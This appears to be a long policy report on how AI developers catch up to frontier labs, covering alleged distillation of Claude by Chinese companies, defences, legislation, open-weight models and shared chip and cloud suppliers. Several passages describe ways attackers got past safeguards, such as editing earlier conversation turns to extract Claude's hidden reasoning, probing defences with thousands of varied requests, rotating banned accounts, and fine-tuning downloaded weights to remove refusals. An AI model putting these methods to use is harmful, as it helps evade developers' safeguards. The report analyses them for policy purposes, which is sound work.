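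Most of the twelve listed models came out too late to have been used for the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so those three fall outside even the period the agencies gave.

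DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, and the agencies may have meant these later versions. If so, most of the list is not evidence about how the original R1 learned to reason.

The entry for Moonshot has a similar problem. The agencies state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only five weeks after Fable 5's public release, and American export controls kept customers from using Fable for part of that time. That left time for little more than a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, a failed attempt by Z.ai. The agencies also count GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI lets anyone download it.

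The advisory gives no figures for its broadest claims. It describes distillation as making development "significantly" faster and cheaper, but doesn't estimate the months or dollars saved. Its main evidence that distillation is central is the billions of tokens extracted, but DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on trillions. Fine-tuning data is far more useful per token than pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't refute the agencies, but the token count alone can't establish their conclusion.

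The agencies may have classified evidence. Anthropic's counts are better public evidence that the campaigns existed because they come from its own traffic, but outsiders can't check them and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee jointly reported that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. Their investigation was mainly about why American companies adopt Chinese models, so it adds little evidence about how those models were made.

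### Replies and counter-charges

In the latest version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denies deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models during the final phase of V3's pre-training, though it admits that the web pages it collected included such text. The denial doesn't cover fine-tuning or the later campaigns against Claude.

Some Chinese engineers and researchers come closer to conceding the point. CNAS reports that Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread, and the Fudan researcher who urged companies to give up shortcuts implied as much. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, accepts that mass collection through fake accounts differs from ordinary distillation. It says the main difficulty for American lawmakers is telling the two apart without harming legitimate research.

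American developers also face a charge of hypocrisy. In covering Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. News organisations and artists are suing other American developers. These disputes make some legal arguments awkward for the American companies, but they don't make the accusations against Chinese companies less likely to be true.

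### Hiding the reasoning

Complete chains of thought are good training data, so Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Attackers had made Claude reveal its full reasoning by editing the earlier parts of the conversation that led to it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, from making such edits.

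These measures also hinder honest customers. A programmer trying to find out why Claude made a mistake can't see its full reasoning, and some legitimate software edits old messages to correct them or to keep a conversation short.

Defences also have to block nearly every attempt. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. A defence that stopped 99.9 percent of those requests would still have let about twelve through, and an attacker may need only one technique that works reliably.

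Summaries of a model's reasoning seem to be much less useful for distillation than the full text. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all allegedly went to great trouble to get Claude's raw reasoning when they could have trained on its visible answers. A controlled test would compare identical student models trained on full reasoning, summaries and answers alone. Anthropic states in its report that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful, but it doesn't provide such a comparison.

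Hiding Claude's reasoning does not stop a follower from using Claude to clean data or grade its own model's work, because these tasks require only Claude's final answers. Z.ai and Xiaomi allegedly used Claude for both.

### Finding the accounts

Developers also look for suspicious accounts. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned that many ways of finding them would also flag legitimate customers. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

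When few accounts are distilling, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts are distilling, and its detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent.

Checking accounts one at a time makes it easy to confuse distillation with honest use. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, which an honest company running coding agents could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and tries to trace them to one organisation. This works better, but the effect is short-lived, because the organisation can switch accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts,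 Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set.

The security agencies recommend a harsher response, which is to make the answers given to suspected distillers less useful. This could hurt a follower more than a ban would, since the follower would pay for bad data and might train on it. But in the example above, most of those getting worse answers would be honest customers, and unlike people whose accounts are closed, they might never find out. The agencies also report that Chinese companies already check for such tampering.

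Identity checks are a more open approach. Anthropic can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Honest users have to hand over personal documents, while a grey market supplies false or borrowed identities to people who would otherwise fail the checks. Uren points out that students, professors and programmers in China also buy from this market, often 70 to 90 percent below official prices, so it would survive even if no AI company used it. CNAS found a reseller that lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

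Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts bought this way. A company that only buys transcripts never sends Claude a request, so Anthropic can't catch it by studying accounts and would have to shut down the resellers instead.

### Sharing warnings

A distillation campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them. American developers already share some warnings under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it breaks antitrust law. Toner wants the Justice Department to state clearly that developers may cooperate on security.

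Antitrust law is one obstacle to sharing information, and CNAS describes two others. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' inputs or outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. CNAS proposes exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code, so they could find matches without showing each other what the customer wrote. Changing even one word of a prompt would change the code, so a forum would also need to share patterns of behaviour.

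Better sharing of warnings between companies probably burdens honest users less than most other defences, provided companies treat a warning as a reason to investigate. If they automatically ban anyone another company reports, one company's mistake could lock a customer out of every leading model.

### Keeping the best model back

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Withholding a model is the surest way to stop rivals training on its answers, but the developer loses sales and ordinary customers get a weaker model. Uren similarly argues that the American export controls on Mythos and Fable, lifted at the end of June, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models.

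Withholding a model for a while still delays followers. Distillers had no public Mythos-class model to train on until Fable 5 was released, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

Withholding works less well if other companies don't do the same. Z.ai tried to use Fable to improve its models' hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's top model. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September, five months after Mythos Preview's launch, that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Keeping Mythos private had not preserved a long lead in this area, however much Z.ai's own research contributed.

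### Contracts, copyright and fraud

Breaking a developer's terms of service is a breach of contract, but suing for it is difficult when the customer used a false name and lives abroad. A company that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

Copyright probably offers even less protection. The US Copyright Office holds that text a model writes in response to a prompt generally has no human author, and so no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Even if a developer owned a copyright, a rival could argue that training on answers it had paid for was fair use, as AI developers have argued about training on books. In June 2025, the judge in a case brought by authors against Anthropic ruled that training on books was fair use, though keeping pirated copies was not.

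Trade secret law looks more promising because it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and distillers often use false identities. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might qualify. Answers that any customer can buy are hardly secret, although a hidden chain of thought might be. The developer would still have to link particular outputs to the rival model's capabilities, a requirement that the Chinese commentary also identifies as a weakness of American law.

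Using stolen credentials may also be a crime under American fraud and computer-misuse laws. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which shows how hard it would be to enforce such laws against a whole market.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

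Congress has considered punishing the companies directly. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. The government would have to name foreign actors that do this and add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their property in the United States. The first names could become public within 210 days of the bill becoming law, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*.

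The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) quotes critics who object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add protection for open-source development and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, since the government might otherwise rely on whatever AI companies tell it. The dates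 in the security agencies' advisory suggest that this summary is needed.

Adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, might not do much to stop distillation. Z.ai was already on the list when it allegedly ran its distillation campaigns. CNAS explains that the department doesn't count using a model over the internet as an export, so a listing may not prohibit American companies from answering a blacklisted company's requests. CNAS proposes that the president use emergency powers to ban such services, and block the offenders from the American financial system if they continue.

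Such penalties also risk raising tensions with Beijing. In June the administration held back a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, for that reason. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that it had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation by mid-October. A milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared that month. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance for companies, starting with a definition of a distillation attack.

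### Why a narrow focus could backfire

Toner told senators in April that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong but its importance was unclear, and that measures aimed at distillation alone could easily do more harm than good. Rules that limit how American companies sell their models could drive away customers. Staff assigned to look for distillers would have less time to look for people using the same models for cyberattacks. Hackers could still steal a company's weights, which would be far worse than distillation because they would have the whole model rather than only some of its answers.

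Anthropic's later counts make distillation look like a bigger problem than it did when Toner testified. But the same September report supports Toner's preference for defences that work against several threats. It describes a Chinese studio that used resold access to Claude to run more than 20 deceptive dating apps, and virus researchers who reached Claude through similar intermediaries. Action against resellers would hinder all of them, whereas hiding Claude's reasoning would not affect the dating apps.

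## Models anyone can download, from the Llama leak to Qwen and DeepSeek

Distillers need false accounts and resellers because the leading American companies sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a follower can download them. Such a model is called open-weight even if its training data and code stay private.

### What weights give a developer

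The weights save a developer the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek put the final training run for V3 at about $5.6 million and the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. A developer that started from V3's weights would have avoided about 95 percent of the cost of those runs. Both figures leave out experiments and failed attempts, some of which the developer would also have avoided.

An open-weight model can also be a free and legal source of training data for other models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from training on theirs. A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can see the whole chain of thought and the probability of every token, and no provider can cut off the developer's access.

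Finally, the files show the network's design, including the number and size of its layers. In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its own model, Yi-34B, which it trained from scratch. Moonshot later used a design close to DeepSeek-V3's for Kimi K2.

But the weights don't show how to make the next model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that they don't reveal the training text, how the developer filtered it, or whether someone planted hidden behaviour. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo 3, do publish their data and code. Z.ai said that its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning everything after pre-training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*). Anyone could download GLM-5.2, but improving it as Z.ai did also took tasks, graders and chips that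 didn't come with the weights.

Compute has also become a bigger obstacle. The smallest LLaMA model of 2023 took up about 14 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A user needs at least eighteen Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them in memory.

### The LLaMA leak and Alpaca

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then too many people had the weights for this to stop them spreading.

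On 13 March a Stanford team published Alpaca. The team started with 175 example tasks, used an OpenAI model to expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The answers cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

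Stanford did not need the leak, since universities could get LLaMA from Meta. The leak let everyone else try the same thing, and a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made it cheaper still. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If $W$ is a square table of weights with $d$ rows, the model uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. In the smallest LLaMA, $d$ is 4,096, so $W$ has 16.8 million entries. With $r$ set to 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Within days a hobbyist had used LoRA to reproduce Alpaca in a few hours on a single consumer graphics card.

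### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He argued that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and advised Google to work with the open community instead of trying to stay ahead of it.

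Sernau was right that adapting a model had become very cheap, but the adapted models were further behind than they looked. Later that month, researchers at Berkeley reported on open models that they had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked these models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's because the models had picked up its style, but they had improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that open developers needed better base models, which nobody could make for $100.

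*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis based on the WeirdML programming tasks, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first to do so. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train it, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. So a company with a great deal of compute closed that gap, rather than hobbyists using LoRA.

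### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek

Meta officially released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and most companies could use them commercially without paying. The licence had two limits aimed at competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. Meta lifted the second limit when it released Llama 3.1, but required models trained on Llama 3.1's outputs to have "Llama" in their names.

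Llama 2 was far behind the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines four benchmarks from that period into a score on which the best model gets 100. Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B got 86.

Licences did little to control who used the models. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for intelligence work.

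Qwen gradually replaced Llama as the model people usually build on. Alibaba released Qwen in many sizes, mostly under permissive licences, so a university could pick one that fitted its chips. Sequoia cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, and much academic research on reasoning now starts from Qwen.

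DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, showed that an open model could come close to the frontier without a budget like Meta's. Cloutier and colleagues scored it at 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R1, released a month later, was a reasoning model whose full reasoning anyone could read and train on. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that anyone did economically valuable work with R1 itself, but its outputs were still important for training other models.

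### OpenAI returns, and the releases of 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model could run on a single data-center chip, which made it useful to small companies, but it gave OpenAI's main rivals little they didn't already have. Epoch AI scores the larger model at 141 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed. A Qwen model that scores 146 had been free to download since July.

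The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights to follow at the end of the month, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

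### An American student of a Chinese model

On 15 July 2026 Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines pre-trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, before starting reinforcement learning. Inkling is a mixture of experts, meaning that its network is divided into many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. This part of its design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model.

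Thinking Machines says that the fine-tuning used a small fraction of Inkling's compute and that most of the remaining post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Even a little fine-tuning can help a lot, because good starting data speeds up reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero was trained successfully without it, so the fine-tuning probably saved Thinking Machines time and money rather than making possible something it couldn't have achieved otherwise.

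| Test | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K2.6 (April) | Inkling (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 51.3 | 71.3 | 63.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 76.8 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.9 | 91.1 | 87.2 |

In these scores, published by Thinking Machines, Inkling was roughly level with its teacher on two tests and well ahead on the third. But it was behind the teacher's successor on all three, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day. An open-weight teacher helped a new company get within several months of Moonshot, which was several months behind the leaders.

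The case also shows how capability can pass through several companies. If Moonshot used some of its alleged exchanges with Claude to train Kimi K2.5, Inkling may have learned a little from Claude indirectly. Sequoia argues that this indirect route is the only lawful one for most American developers, since they are not allowed to train on Claude or GPT directly. It suggests that the leading companies sell training rights to approved American and allied firms. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from such an arrangement.

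### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, the team behind WeirdML and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have all measured the gap. AISI tests models' hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and some simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

| Source | What it tested | Lag in months |
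|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Programming, web research and office tasks | 5–6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Checking furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
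| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Analysts disagree even about how long open models took to match o1-preview. *How far behind are open models?* gives a figure of 4.3 months, based on individual benchmark scores that R1 matched. Cloutier and colleagues averaged several tests and found that open models caught up after 8.5 months, with DeepSeek's updated R1. Open models still hadn't caught up after 11 months on WeirdML's unusual programming tasks.

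Much of this comes from the choice of tests, since makers of open models seem to tune them more to well-known benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their average. Testers with private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting elsewhere can lower the model's score.

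The definition of "caught up" matters almost as much. For its May figure, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. This rule is generous, and noisier scores make the measured lag shorter. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier.

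Epoch's gap in points also suggests that four months is too low. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

Researchers agree less about whether the gap is growing. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each period of AI development, open models have caught up about twice as fast as in the one before. By their dates, matching GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 17 months, matching o1-preview took 8.5 and matching Claude Opus 4.5 took 4.8. But those are only three cases, and each measures the time taken to match the first important closed model of a period. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7. The WeirdML team looked at 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed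 from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025.

The best single estimate of the lag seems to be about six months for familiar kinds of work, and longer for unfamiliar problems. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

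### Who gains from a free model

A free model helps most the companies whose own models are weak or that have none. As of mid-August 2026, Kimi K3 had a score of 157.3 on the ECI, so a company with no model of its own could have downloaded it and been 4.4 months behind the leader. MiniMax, whose best model scored 147.8, could have gained 9.5 points by switching to K3, or about eight months of progress. Meta and DeepSeek could have gained 2.1 points, or less than two months, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained nothing, because their own models were better.

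This is a rough guide, since a company might do better by applying its own training methods to K3. But it shows why open weights alone can't put a follower in first place. They bring distant followers up to the level of the best open model, whose maker had to reach that level some other way. The gap between the two leaders, then under a month, had nothing to do with open weights.

Near rivals can benefit in smaller ways. They can read about a design such as DeepSeek's MLA and test it on a working model. They can also use open models as tools. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release because it was fast and nobody could change it in the middle of their work. Some ran it on their own companies' chips. Using open models this way helps leaders as much as followers, so it doesn't clearly narrow the gap between them.

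Open models could also weaken the leaders by taking their customers. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that a typical leading open model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 percent less. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If the leaders earned less, they could buy less compute, which is a large part of their advantage.

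Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, even as open models improved quickly. So far, customers seem willing to pay for a model that is six months ahead. That could change if a six-month-old model becomes good enough for most work, even if open models get no closer to the frontier.

### Companies that stopped, and companies that started

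AISI notes that once people have downloaded a model, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, fix safeguards or withdraw it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

But an old model quickly loses its value to a company trying to catch up. If every developer had stopped publishing weights after Kimi K3, the best open model would have been about 16 months behind the frontier by the following August. So if new releases stopped, open models would be little help in catching up with the frontier within a year or two.

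Some companies have moved in that direction. Meta was the best-known defender of open weights until July 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Meta released a downloadable model again in October 2026, but it was weaker than Muse Wonder.

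Alibaba has been selective for longer. It kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private in January 2025, Qwen3-Max that September and Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026, while continuing to publish other Qwen models. Even Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios. By October, though, Epoch AI was listing the model as the top open-weight model for hacking.

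Other companies have become more open. Moonshot kept Kimi k1.5 private in January 2025 but published K2's weights six months later, and OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Publishing makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because free weights attract users who might never try its paid service. It makes less sense once the company has a model people will pay for, as Meta and Alibaba seem to have concluded. If this pattern holds, a developer is most likely to stop publishing just as its models become good enough to help close rivals.

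### What governments have done

The United States has done little to restrict open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models. The White House now has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the scheme does not yet cover open ones.

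An American ban on publishing weights would have little effect on the best open models, because they come from China. Beijing has much more power over their release, and it began to consider using that power in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits. Later that month, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in a speech in Shanghai. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) warned against reading the speech as a promise of openness and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

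On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export technologies on a separate restricted list if they followed the rules. The draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

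Six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). For now, Beijing seems to want a say over each release rather than to stop releases altogether. The API exemption would still let foreign developers train on Chinese models' answers, though they would lose access to the weights and might need the company's permission.

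No single company can close this channel. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private, anyone could still have downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less than two months behind it. Keeping the best open models from foreign users would take a decision by all the leading Chinese developers or by the Chinese government.

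## Chips, clouds, software and data bought from the same suppliers

A developer that downloads a free model still needs chips to improve it, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Developers that guard their methods from each other rent computers from the same cloud companies, write their code with the same free software and buy training data from the same firms.

### Who buys what from whom

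Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes how AI chips are made. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines, mostly in Taiwan, to make chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip and is its most expensive part. Nvidia's designs account for over 66 percent of the AI computing power in use.

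The table shows the main developers that depended on each layer in 2026.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, chip factories, memory | ASML; TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All the leading American developers; Chinese developers when they use Nvidia chips |
| Chips | Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, most Chinese developers |
| Chips | Google (TPU) | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
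| Chips | Amazon (Trainium) | Anthropic; OpenAI under a 2026 agreement |
| Clouds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | OpenAI and Anthropic for most of their compute; Meta for part of its own |
| Software | PyTorch, CUDA, JAX | OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek (PyTorch); Google and xAI (JAX); anyone with Nvidia chips (CUDA) |
| Training data and practice tasks | Surge AI, Mercor, Turing, Scale AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

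PyTorch is a free toolkit for building neural networks that Meta created and later handed to an independent foundation. JAX is Google's free alternative, and CUDA is the software programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. Shared software makes it easier to hire from a rival, because a recruit who has used PyTorch for years doesn't have to learn a new system first.

Huawei is the main exception to this pattern. It designs its own Ascend chips and has them made elsewhere because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with the export rules of the time.

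### How a common supplier levels rivals

When a supplier sells its newest equipment to everyone who can pay, no customer has it exclusively. By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing power came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and xAI was filling its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with Blackwell chips too.

Selling to both leaders and followers stops the leader's advantage from growing, but doesn't shrink it. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100, from 2016. A leader that outspends a follower tenfold has ten times the compute if both buy H100s. If only the leader could buy H100s and the follower had to use P100s, the same spending would give the leader 170 times as much.

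Suppliers also use what they learn from one customer to improve what they sell to others. In 2012 ASML needed money to develop extreme ultraviolet machines, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung put a total of about €1.4 billion into its research. Intel paid the most, €829 million, but ASML made the results available to every chipmaker. TSMC was using the machines in mass production by 2019, about four years before Intel.

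Anthropic's engineers have written low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chips and advised Amazon on the design of later versions. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, so it will benefit from chips that its closest rival helped to improve. Free software spreads improvements even faster. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which computes a Transformer's attention with far fewer memory reads and writes. PyTorch included it the following year, and developers who had never read the paper got the faster version by updating their software.

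### Investing in several rivals at once

A supplier also earns more when it has several strong customers, since a single dominant buyer could dictate prices. The big cloud providers have even invested in AI developers that compete with each other and, in some cases, with the providers' own models.

Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer for years, but in November 2025 it promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, alongside up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini. Much of this money comes back to the investors as payment for chips and cloud services, and they profit whichever developer is ahead.

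These investments have helped keep at least two companies at the frontier. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic would have struggled to find the compute to catch up with OpenAI. But the cloud providers backed companies that already looked like winners, not every follower.

Developers now also rent computing power to each other. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has leased all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more at the end of 2025. xAI, which was several months behind, may therefore have raised a leader's capacity by more than a quarter. It presumably needed the money more than the chips, and it was also expanding Colossus 2.

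### Data vendors and the Scale AI affair

Companies that sell training data know more about their customers' plans than a chipmaker does. A developer that wants its model to get better at tax law has to tell the vendor what kinds of questions to write and how to grade the answers, which reveals the developer's goal and its model's current weakness. Some vendors also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as a working copy of an online shop where a model can learn to place orders. A vendor that has built one for its first customer can build a similar one for the next more cheaply.

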